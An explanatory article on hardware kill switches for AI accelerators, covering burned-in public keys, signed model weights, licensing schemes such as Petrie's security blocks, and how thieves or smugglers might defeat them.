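# Hardware kill switches for AI chips: burned-in public keys and the risk of key compromise

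## What is a burned-in key, and how could it disable an AI chip?

A burned-in key is a number that a chip maker permanently fixes in a chip's circuits so the chip can check digital signatures. Phones and embedded computers already use such keys to block start-up software that the manufacturer has not approved. Since about 2024, several researchers have proposed something similar for accelerators, the chips (mostly data center GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI models. These accelerators would run only with a signature from an approved party. The signature might cover a temporary license to operate, or one particular copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who could not get signatures could not use the chip. This is usually called a hardware kill switch, though in most designs the chip stops because it lacks approval, not because someone sends it an order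 to stop.

The scheme's security then depends on keeping one number secret, the private key used to make the signatures. Anyone who has it can approve anything, and if it leaks, nobody can replace the matching public key burned into the chip.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing the file changes the number, and with a good hash function nobody can find two files that produce the same number. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, specifies the hash function SHA2-256, whose output is 256 bits long whether the input is a few lines of code or a model with a trillion weights.

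A key pair is two matching numbers, a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. Working out the private key from the public one should take far more computation than anyone can do.

This example uses a signature scheme called RSA, with numbers far smaller than real ones. Suppose a model has four weights: 12, 7, 3 and 15. As a toy hash, add them up and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 37, so the hash is 4. The issuer's private key is 7, so the issuer raises the hash to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which is distributed with the model. The chip holds the public key, which is the numbers 3 and 33. It raises the signature to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 4. It also hashes the weights and gets 4, so it accepts the model.

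Suppose someone changes the second weight from 7 to 8. The hash becomes 5, but the old signature still gives 4, so the chip rejects the file. A signature of 14 would pass, but calculating it requires the private key.

With numbers this small, an attacker could try all 33 possibilities, or split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real keys are large enough to make both attacks impractical. An earlier version of OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* specified 3,072-bit RSA keys, which are about 925 decimal digits long. The toy hash is also useless in practice, because weights of 13, 6, 3 and 15 have the same sum and would pass with the same signature.

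The public key goes into the chip, and the private key stays with the issuer. The scheme depends on this division because it lets a company sell a million chips without putting the private key in any of them. Someone who cuts a chip open and reads the key under a microscope learns only the public key, which the issuer could safely publish.

### Mask ROM, fuses and antifuses

Chip makers have a few ways to make a number permanent, and they differ mainly in when somebody has to choose it.

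With mask ROM, engineers choose the key when they design the chip. They draw the number into the chip's layout, and the factory prints it with the rest of the circuit, using patterned plates called masks. Every chip made from the same masks carries the same key, and a different key requires new masks and new chips.

A manufacturer can set fuses after the factory has made the chip, so different batches can receive different keys. An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a thin link of metal or silicide that a strong current permanently breaks. An antifuse starts as a gap, and a voltage pulse turns it into a permanent connection. In both cases, a bit can change from zero to one but not back. *Secure Boot*, NVIDIA's guide for its Jetson embedded computers, gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can become 3 or 5 because that only adds ones to the binary number, but can never become 4 because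 that would turn a one back into a zero. An attacker therefore cannot write an arbitrary new key over the old one, but could still change its remaining zeros to ones. To prevent this, Jetson chips have another fuse that blocks most later writes.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends storing a kill switch's public key in mask ROM, because a key written after manufacture could be misconfigured, accidentally or deliberately. OpenTitan, by contrast, moved its public keys from ROM to one-time-programmable memory. *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes writing them at manufacture, so that each product can have its own keys and later production can switch to new ones. With mask ROM, fewer people on the production line can tamper with the key, but if the matching private key leaks partway through a production run, changing the public key requires a new set of masks.

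A public key needs protection only against alteration, so it does not matter if someone reads it by physically inspecting the chip. Inspection is a serious problem for secret keys. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs with secret keys, notes that an electron microscope can tell a blown eFuse from an intact one, and that antifuses are harder, but still possible, to read.

Manufacturers can save space by burning in a hash of the public key instead of the key itself. The signed file then includes the full public key, and the chip hashes it and checks the result against its fuses before using the key. Caliptra, an open-source security block from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, reserves 384 fuse bits for a hash of the manufacturer's public keys, an eighth of what one 3,072-bit RSA key would need.

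A key does nothing until some circuit or code reads it and acts on the result. Engineers call the first part to do this the root of trust, and every later security check relies on it. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, the root of trust in the company's car chips consists of the boot ROM (unchangeable code that runs first at every start) and fuses that NVIDIA programs. When OpenTitan starts up, its ROM hashes the next piece of software, checks that software's signature against the stored public keys, and hands over control only if the check passes. That software then checks the piece after it, and so on. If any check fails, the device does not start.

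The manufacturer must switch on secure boot in NVIDIA's car chips at the factory, and no later update can do it. A burned-in check would likewise cover only accelerators built to include it, not those already in service.

### Firmware, licenses and model copies

The proposals get confusing because a chip could require a signature on quite different things.

Burned-in keys are already used to check firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 accelerator, which describes a check of the firmware before the GPU can start. This check blocks altered firmware but does not limit who uses the chip or which models they run.

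A license is a signed message that lets a chip work for a limited time or amount of computation. The example license in Petrie's firmware design names one chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse, and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock features of processors they already have.

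O'Gara and colleagues would put the license issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify. Petrie's firmware design stores it inside the firmware, which is trustworthy only because the chip maker signed it. Someone could then defeat the lock with either the regulator's private key, by producing licenses, or the chip maker's, by signing firmware that skips the license check.

A signed model copy is a model file with a signature showing that the key holder approved its exact weights. Changing even one weight requires a new signature, so an owner who wanted to fine-tune an approved model would have to go back to the issuer. Signed model copies are the least developed of the options. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) comes fairly close. It would require accelerators to verify signatures on all the code they execute, including the small programs that carry out individual steps of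 a model's arithmetic, but this requirement doesn't cover the weights, which are data. A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes enforcing safety rules for openly released models in the GPU itself.

If an accelerator were stolen, a firmware check alone would barely restrict the thief, who could run any model on the manufacturer's own software. A license check would let the thief run any model, but only until the allowance ran out. A model check would let the thief run only approved copies of models, but for as long as the hardware lasted.

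### Stopping on a signal or stopping without one

A kill switch could shut down a chip by sending it a signed "off" message, but a thief could block the message by keeping the chip offline. Petrie's off-switch paper rejects this approach because there is no reliable way to reach a chip in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

The alternative is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless approval keeps arriving. In Petrie's version, the chip has a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each valid license raises the allowance, each operation lowers it, and the chip halts when it reaches zero. To get a license, the chip produces a nonce, a number used once, and the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce, so old licenses can't be reused. A thief can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it, because it halts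 once the allowance runs out. An honest owner's chip would also halt if its connection failed for too long, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days.

NVIDIA objects to all of these mechanisms. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company said that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any, and described a hardwired one as a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. Part of its objection is to remote shutdown without the owner's consent, which does not fit licensing very well. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, favors research on licensing but states that licensing implies no power to shut a chip down at will. NVIDIA's objection to single points of failure is harder to answer, because a burned-in key with one private key behind it fits that description closely.

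A model check alone is neither kind of switch, because it needs no message or renewal. Once the issuer has signed a copy, the approval never lapses. To cut off a chip that already has signed copies, a designer would have to add licenses or put an expiry date in the signature.

### Signing a model and encrypting it

Signing limits what a chip will run, while encryption limits which hardware a model will run on. The two are easy to confuse because both tie models to hardware.

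*Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on small devices, uses the encrypting approach. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one device can recover it. The device recovers it with its own private key, which is stored in its fuses. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for building AI rules into hardware, lists a similar requirement, that weights work only on specific devices, among its possible uses.

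In this arrangement the chip does hold a secret, and anyone who extracts it can unlock the model. A thief with a Tessera-style device could not use the developer's model elsewhere, but the encryption would not stop the thief from running a different model on the device. Signing prevents a thief from loading an unsigned model on the locked chip, but a signed copy is still an ordinary readable file that will run on any accelerator that lacks the check. A designer who wants to control both the chips and the models needs both techniques.

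Device secrets like Tessera's are usually stored in a secure enclave, such as the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor that protects keys and data from the rest of the machine. Unlike a burned-in key, the keys in some enclave designs can be replaced.

### Stolen, diverted and salvaged chips

How much a burned-in key achieves depends on who ends up with the chip, and three cases cover most of the ground.

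Theft from a data center is the simplest case, since the thief has the hardware and no relationship with the issuer. Most recent reports are of thefts on the road. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes a shipment that left Oakland in August 2026 on a truck posing as a food transporter and vanished. The motive is resale value. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that an NVIDIA server that costs about $550,000 in the United States sells for more than $1.1 million in China. A chip taken from a working data center could be more useful to a thief than one taken from a truck, because the disks next to it may hold signed model copies.

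A diverted chip reaches a forbidden buyer through an apparently lawful sale. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In such a case, the issuer may believe the customer is legitimate and keep sending licenses. Other forbidden users rent chips remotely and never take possession of them. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports a new American rule against renting restricted chips over the internet from data centers abroad. A chip rented this way stays at its declared location, and its licenses are genuine.

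The salvaged chip comes from scrapped or abandoned equipment, perhaps many years after manufacture. Evidence for this case is thin. The closest is a set of reports from November 2023, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with five-year-old A100 accelerators have tripled in price, so there is demand for old hardware. Rebuilding can remove a lock on the circuit board, but not a key burned into the chip itself. The salvager's main advantage is time, because after ten years the key's issuer may have closed, and its private key may have passed to a successor or leaked.

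## How would a chip check that a model copy is signed?

A chip would check a real model much as it checked the four toy weights. It would hash the model, then use the burned-in public key to check whether the issuer signed that hash. A real model is billions of times larger, but the size is manageable. Making the check unavoidable is harder, because an accelerator's circuits do not distinguish a model from any other set of numbers.

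### Hashing a terabyte of weights

An ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a chip with thousands of processing units could use only one of them. A Merkle tree lets the units work in parallel. The issuer cuts the file into blocks and hashes each block separately, then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. The issuer signs only this last hash, called the root.

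For example, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB. Splitting it into 1 MB blocks and hashing each block gives a million 32-byte hashes, or 32 MB in total. Hashing these in pairs leaves 500,000 hashes, then 250,000, and after 20 rounds a single 32-byte root. The signature on the root adds a few hundred bytes if the issuer uses RSA.

When someone loads the model, the chip hashes the weights in the same way to compute a root. It then recovers the signed root from the signature, as in the RSA example, and compares the two. If they match, the chip runs the model. If one weight has changed, the hash of its block changes, and so do all 20 hashes between that block and the root. The roots then don't match, and the chip doesn't run the model.

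*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) implements this kind of check in software for NVIDIA GPUs. Its largest test model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, the 1 TB model would take about 50 minutes, which fits the "tens of minutes" that *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives for models of that size.

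Gan and Ghodsi's fastest method was usually 11 to 269 times quicker on a GPU, where each thread hashed its own 8 KB block. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it. The largest speed-up would cut the 50 minutes to about 11 seconds. Moving 1 TB into a GPU would take longer, about 31 seconds at the 32 GB a second that Spoczynski and Melara give for PCIe 5.0, a standard connection between processors and GPUs. If the chip hashed the weights as they arrived, the check would add little to the loading time.

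However, Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user wants the check to work. Their attacker tampers with a model on its way to an honest user, who runs the checking software. A thief with a stolen accelerator has no reason to run that software, or could replace it with software that approves every model. A kill switch would need a dedicated hashing circuit, or hashing code that the chip's root of trust had verified. A failed check would also have to stop the chip from doing any useful arithmetic.

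### Telling a model from other arithmetic

An AI chip multiplies and adds whatever numbers a program gives it. Its memory holds weights, users' questions and intermediate results, which are all stored as numbers and look alike. If the chip checked for a signature only on the numbers that a program declared to be weights, an unsigned model could still run if the program declared its weights as ordinary input.

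The chip would therefore have to refuse unsigned programs too. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this protection usually covers only the firmware, and that other software is easy to modify or replace.

Signing every program would still not be enough, because a signed program that multiplies any two tables of numbers will also multiply unsigned weights. Each approved program would have to take its weights only from memory the chip had checked, so the issuer could not approve general-purpose programs for matrix arithmetic. Customers who write their own GPU programs would need approval for each one. For a research laboratory, this might be a bigger burden than getting its models signed.

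More specialized chips would make this easier. *GuardNN* (2020), a research design for a secure accelerator, is based on the fact that accelerators need only a fairly small set of operations, unlike general-purpose processors. *MGX* (2020), also a research design, has one command for loading a model and another for running or training it, so a signature check could go inside the loading command. The *MGX* chip can send a remote user hashes of the weights and of the model's definition, which sets out how the weights fit together. A signature would need to cover both, since the same weights arranged differently make a different model. But *MGX* only reports these hashes so that users can confirm that their own model is running, and it has no list of forbidden or approved models.

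Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a separate "Guarantee Processor" in the path of data entering and leaving the accelerator. It could block a workload without anyone having to trust the accelerator's internal operation, but it would have to infer from that data what the accelerator was computing.

### Changes after the check

A check at loading time can't detect changes made to the weights afterward. Spoczynski and Melara describe this problem for systems in which the main processor hashes a model and then sends it to the GPU. Someone with access to the connection or the GPU's memory could alter the weights after the check and before the GPU uses them. Hashing the weights on the GPU detects changes made during the transfer, but not changes made in memory after the hash. An accelerator keeps most of its data in memory chips separate from the processor, and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN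 Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes this memory, in conventional designs, as untrusted and open to tampering.

Repeating the whole check constantly would be too slow. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip reads many or all of the model's weights from memory. Spoczynski and Melara put the memory speed of high-end GPUs at up to 3 TB a second. To keep up, the chip would have to hash continuously, more than 30 times faster than in the 11-second estimate above.

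Secure accelerator designs instead store a short check value with each piece of data in outside memory, and verify it when the piece comes back. The chip must therefore fetch the check values and do extra cryptography. Much of the research is about reducing this overhead. *MGX* claims "near-zero overhead" in its full title, and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* reports cutting the performance overhead by more than 12%. These designs are plausible ways to protect weights after loading, but they need changes to the accelerator's memory system as well as a burned-in key.

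### Training, fine-tunes and adapters

A chip that ran only signed weights could not train a model, because training changes the weights at every step and the changed weights would not match any signature.

The chip could not safely sign the new weights itself either. Gan and Ghodsi's software has the GPU sign a model when the developer saves it, and copies the developer's private key into the GPU's memory to do so. In a kill switch, this would put the issuer's private key inside chips that a thief might steal. A designer could require signed weights only on chips sold for running finished models, and control training chips with licenses instead.

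Developers also change finished models. They fine-tune them, shrink them by storing each weight less precisely, or add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior without altering the original weights. A chip that checked only the original weights would approve the model with any adapter attached. Spoczynski and Melara say that verification has to cover the adapter too, and tie it to the model it belongs with.

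Each new version of a model needs a new signature, but a Merkle tree reduces the hashing required. If only one block changes, the issuer can recalculate that block's hash and the 20 hashes above it instead of hashing the entire model again.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. If one issuer had to sign them all, Gan and Ghodsi's GPU, which takes about 9 milliseconds per signature once the hashing is done, would need about five hours to produce the signatures. Reviewing the models to decide which to sign would take a thousand person-years, at one hour per model and 2,000 working hours a year. If the issuer skipped the review, a signature would show only where a model came from.

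### Models spread over many chips

The 1 TB model would not fit in an accelerator with 80 GB of memory, so its owner would have to split it among several accelerators. No single chip could then hash all the weights and calculate the root.

The tree lets a chip compute the root without holding the whole model. Suppose 16 chips each hold up to 65,536 blocks, or about 66 GB. Each chip hashes its own blocks and combines them, over 16 rounds, into one hash. Reaching the root takes four more rounds, each of which needs one hash from a part of the model that the chip doesn't hold. Ordinary software can supply these four hashes, 128 bytes in all. The chip doesn't have to trust that software, because a false hash would produce the wrong root.

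Spoczynski and Melara propose that the GPUs exchange hashes and build the tree together, which assumes that GPUs within the same protected system can coordinate securely. That assumption is reasonable in a company's own data center. But a thief might connect a stolen chip to others that the thief has modified, so it would be safer for each chip to compute the root itself.

Every chip in the group would need the check. If one of the 16 lacked it, a sixteenth of the model could be unsigned. Developers also often divide each layer of a model among several chips and change the division to suit their hardware, so the issuer would have to arrange the blocks to match or sign a separate version for each arrangement.

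### Signed model files today

Developers can already sign models with software, though other people don't have to run it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a library for this. The library supports models of any size and format, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

A standard signature format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists all the files that belong to a model, with a hash of each, and then signs the list. The files can include settings and training data as well as weights. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. Signers can use a plain key pair, their organization's existing certificates, or Sigstore, a service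 that ties a signature to the signer's online identity, so the signer has no long-lived private key to protect.

Several large companies have adopted the format to some degree. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models as people uploaded them. IBM signs models in its Granite family but still calls the feature experimental.

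Google (2025) says the purpose of signing is to let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created, which protects them from tampered downloads. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe or that anyone other than its publisher approved it. On Kaggle, the signature would identify whoever uploaded the model. If a check fails, the user learns that something is wrong but can still run the model.

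A kill switch could use the same file format. NVIDIA, which opposes kill switches, helped write the format and has already built signing into its publishing process. A kill switch would still need a chip that won't run a model when the signature check fails.

### A safety certificate for GPUs

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes a similar check, in which a GPU would refuse to load a model unless it had a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. The author compares this to the certificates that websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. The main concern is openly released models, which anyone can download and run without the monitoring that AI companies apply to their own services.

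The comparison with websites is limited because a browser checks certificates for its user, who generally wants to avoid fake sites. A GPU would be checking them against the wishes of any user who wanted to run a forbidden model, and that user might own the machine.

The author would ideally put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions. That would be much quicker than designing a new chip, but it would leave the check in software on the user's own computer. One reader replied that it would be better to build the check into the chip, as Apple does to stop its processors from running software it hasn't signed. The author also mentions a proof of concept, which uses a security feature of AMD's server processors because CUDA's source code is closed.

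The author acknowledges leaving open who would issue the certificates and why NVIDIA would agree to limit what its customers can run. There is also no reliable way to determine that a model is safe, so the author proposes certifying only the original versions of published models, on the assumption that their developers built in reasonable safeguards. This would block all fine-tuned versions, including harmless ones. To spare researchers and hobbyists, the author suggests applying the rule only to models judged dangerously powerful. But the chip would then need a way to recognize a powerful model that had no certificate, which brings back the problem of telling a model from other arithmetic.

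### Accelerators on sale

No accelerator on sale appears from its documentation to refuse unsigned weights, though a manufacturer could have such a feature without publishing it.

Tesla's self-driving chip may come closest to checking a model's signature. According to WikiChip, a reference site on processors, the chip's security system ensures that it runs only code signed by Tesla. If Tesla packages and signs the model's weights with that code, the effect could be similar to a model check, but WikiChip mentions only code.

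Apple's Neural Engine, the AI accelerator in its phones and computers, relies on the operating system to check signatures. *Security and isolation*, a chapter of an unofficial guide to the engine, reports that a driver checks the signature on each compiled program before passing it on. The engine's own firmware checks only that the program is properly laid out, with no cryptography. Apple also runs its own AI servers, which it doesn't sell as accelerators. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how these servers verify that only code authorized by Apple is running. Some small chips offer encryption instead. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* shows developers how to encrypt a model's weights for one of the company's microcontrollers, which protects the model from copying.

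Petrie's off-switch paper mentions licenses that would permit only specific model weights, but leaves them to future work. Its design spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each controlling a minor operation such as routing data. No circuit has access to the whole model, so another part of the chip would have to hash the weights.

Even with a finished design, the check would take years to reach most of the accelerators used for the most advanced AI development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for that work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By those estimates, if manufacturers started work in December 2026, chips with the check would displace the older ones between 2030 and 2034.

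## Would the check stop someone who has stolen or salvaged the chip?

A signature check alone would not stop a thief who also had a signed model. The signature never expires, so the thief can run that model indefinitely on the stolen chip and on any other stolen chip with the same burned-in key. If the issuer has signed an openly released model, the thief doesn't need to steal the model, because anyone can download a signed copy.

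A designer could close this gap by tying each approval to one chip, giving it an expiry date, or making it work only once. Each of these requires the chip to have more than a public key.

### Limiting an approval by chip, date or use

To tie an approval to one chip, the issuer adds the chip's ID number to the message before signing it, and the chip rejects messages with any other ID. The ID can be public, but it has to be permanent, because a thief who could change it could make a thousand chips share one approval. The ID would have to go in fuses, not mask ROM, because it differs from chip to chip. Each chip also needs its own signature, but at the 9 milliseconds per signature that Gan and Ghodsi measured, one GPU could sign a model for a million chips in two and a half hours.

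Chip IDs would stop one signed copy from being used on other chips, but they wouldn't help if a thief took a chip together with the copy signed for it.

An expiry date would help there, but the chip would need a clock that the thief can't change. A server usually gets the date from a battery-powered clock on its circuit board or from the network, and a thief controls both. The chip could count its own clock cycles instead, but the count would stop while the chip sat unpowered in a warehouse. The clock would have to keep running after someone unplugged the server, possibly for years. O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components they review.

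For single-use approvals, the chip can record the ones it has accepted in memory that a thief can't restore to an earlier state. Petrie points out that ordinary flash memory isn't enough even if the chip signs the record, because an old record also has a valid signature. Fuses would work because they change in only one direction, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. For example, if a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per approval, each approval would have to cover about 18 days for the bits to last five years.

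If the chip uses a nonce instead, it doesn't have to keep a record of old approvals, but it needs a channel to the issuer for every renewal.

### Licensing through a firmware update

Petrie's two designs use different combinations of these fixes. The 2024 design relies on chip IDs and a record of used licenses because accelerators already on sale might be able to support both.

After the chip verifies its firmware, the firmware looks for a stored license. It accepts the license only if the device ID matches the chip's, the license number is higher than any used before, the allowance is sensible, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the license number and lets the chip work until the allowance runs out.

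The check requires three security features: firmware verification, memory that attackers can't easily modify, and rollback protection. Rollback protection is a counter that only goes up and blocks firmware older than a set version. Without it, an owner could reinstall firmware from before the licensing rule. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has the required memory, since it must store the minimum version number somewhere, but it isn't clear how much of that memory is free.

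Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six, with deployment possible within a year. No manufacturer appears to have taken this up.

A thief could use any licenses left on a stolen chip. The design ideally stores several at once so that honest customers don't face interruptions. Customers could also stockpile licenses on purpose. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they issue more.

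Firmware flaws are harder to deal with. Rollback protection blocks only versions older than the chip's last update, so a stolen chip would still accept any flawed version that the manufacturer released later. The manufacturer can release a fix, but it can't make a thief install it. Petrie also acknowledges that the design is open to physical attacks without changes to the hardware.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

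Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has the issuer's public key in mask ROM, a random number generator, a circuit for checking signatures, and a counter for its usage allowance. It also contains a small part of the chip's ordinary logic, such as an adder. If a block has no allowance, it stops that logic, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

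Each block generates its own 128-bit nonce and needs its own license. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, sends them to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner, and delivers each license to the right block. The controller and the network don't have to be secure, because a block would reject any license altered on the way.

The allowance starts at zero at every power-on, so a thief who unplugs a server to carry it away ends up with chips that don't work. After a power cut, an owner's chips also stay idle until new licenses arrive.

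The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator might add only 70. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The nonces have to be long enough that an old license never fits a new nonce. Petrie's estimate of the risk assumes 36 trillion past licenses, but the calculation given for that number (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, licensed twice a day for five years) comes to 3.65 trillion. The larger figure fits 10,000 blocks per chip. The mistake makes no practical difference, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. Even with 36 trillion old licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 1 in 10²⁵. A thief who generated a billion nonces a second for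 ten years would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of a match. These odds assume that the generator is truly random. If someone could bias it toward a few values, old licenses would start to fit new nonces, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

The number of licenses matters more for the issuer. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the issuer would have to make about 230,000 signatures a second. It could probably sign one Merkle root for all of a chip's nonces instead, but each block would then have to do more hashing. The nonces also raise a privacy problem, because 10,000 blocks produce 160 kB of random-looking data per renewal, which could hide secrets being smuggled out. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry the owners of isolated data centers.

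In the main version of the design, a nonce doesn't show which chip produced it, so a licensed customer could submit nonces from stolen chips and get genuine licenses for them, as long as the total number of requests looked normal. The issuer could prevent this by putting a permanent chip ID in each license, as in the firmware design, and the chip still wouldn't have to hold a secret.

### Blocks that don't rely on the same cryptography

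Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one discovery wouldn't unlock all of them. A block without a random number generator could make its nonce from a permanent ID and a license counter, using up one antifuse bit per license. For daily licenses, 2,000 bits would last about five and a half years. But writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

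Another kind of block would share a secret key with the issuer. This design wouldn't depend on public key cryptography, but an attacker could try to extract the key from the block. Petrie proposes giving every block a different key, so that extracting one key unlocks only one block.

The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the issuer a copy. To renew, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions. Each license reveals up to 50 bits, so after about 100 licenses an eavesdropper could know half of the secret. The eavesdropper would then typically know 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. Petrie calculates that trying all 2²⁵ possibilities at one per second would take about a year.

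That looks optimistic. Suppose the block picks new positions after each failed attempt. The attacker has an even chance of knowing each bit and otherwise an even chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting it right is three in four. The chance of getting all 50 right is about 1 in 1.8 million, so at one or two seconds per attempt, passing the check would take roughly three to six weeks. A larger secret or a limit on failed attempts would help, but as described this variant would only delay the attacker.

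### Prototypes

Nobody appears to have built Petrie's 2025 design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described chips that need an operating license as a proposal.

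*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes what may be the closest working system. The system, built on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture), puts a gate between the main processor and an unmodified accelerator. A separate circuit board approves each job, which is one multiplication of two tables of numbers, and encrypts the job's settings together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job before releasing any part of it, and accepts only sequence numbers higher than the last one. In tests with a small computer running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

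The result suggests that single-use approvals needn't slow an accelerator much. But El-Hadedy designed the gate to guard against faulty or hostile software, not thieves, and physical attacks are outside its scope. The gate shares a secret key with the board that approves the jobs, and a reset erases both that key and the record of used approvals. The system is therefore secure only if attackers can't reset it and load their own key, which someone who owned the device could do. Petrie's blocks handle a reset better, because their key is permanent and a restart only takes away their allowance.

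The approvals also cover the weights' location in memory but not their values, so a job could pass the check after someone had swapped the model.

### Tampering with the chip

Petrie argues that using so many blocks reverses attackers' usual advantage. Attackers normally need to find only one gap, but here they would have to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them, and repeat this on every chip. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, that budget would come to $10 per block across 10,000 chips.

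Editing a chip's circuits costs more than that. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild microscopic connections. A forum commenter, jonathan h, estimates that a single edit would probably cost less than $1,000. The commenter is with TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI hardware and so has a commercial interest in tampering looking cheap. If the estimate is right, a single lock would offer little protection, since an H100 costs about $30,000 according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Editing 10,000 locks at the same price would cost up to $10 million per chip.

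Petrie adds that the smallest features on advanced chips are too fine for most of these tools. The commenter disagrees because some beams are finer than the common type. Even so, the number of edits required seems like the better defense.

The calculation no longer holds if the attacker finds a weakness that all the blocks share. A design mistake in one block would appear in every copy. A glitch (a brief disturbance in the power supply or a pulse of laser light) can also make a circuit skip a check. A glitch attack eventually broke Microsoft's Xbox One console. Petrie proposes that blocks run their checks at random times, so that one glitch can't disrupt them all, and that they contain detectors that reset the allowance. Programs might also avoid the locked parts of the chip, so designers would have to route every useful path through several blocks. A thief might settle for a partly working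 chip, since manufacturers already sell accelerators with faulty sections switched off.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough, because security chips in bank cards need space for extra circuits that detect glitches and keep power use from revealing secrets. Petrie's main design keeps no secrets on the chip, so it mostly avoids the need to hide power use, but it would still need glitch detectors. Even if each block tripled in size, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors, so space is unlikely to rule out the design. Ansari also objects that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie treats that spread as the main strength and mentions enclosures as an optional addition.

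Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat for governments than editing chips one at a time, because a hidden flaw could affect an entire production run. Petrie would audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

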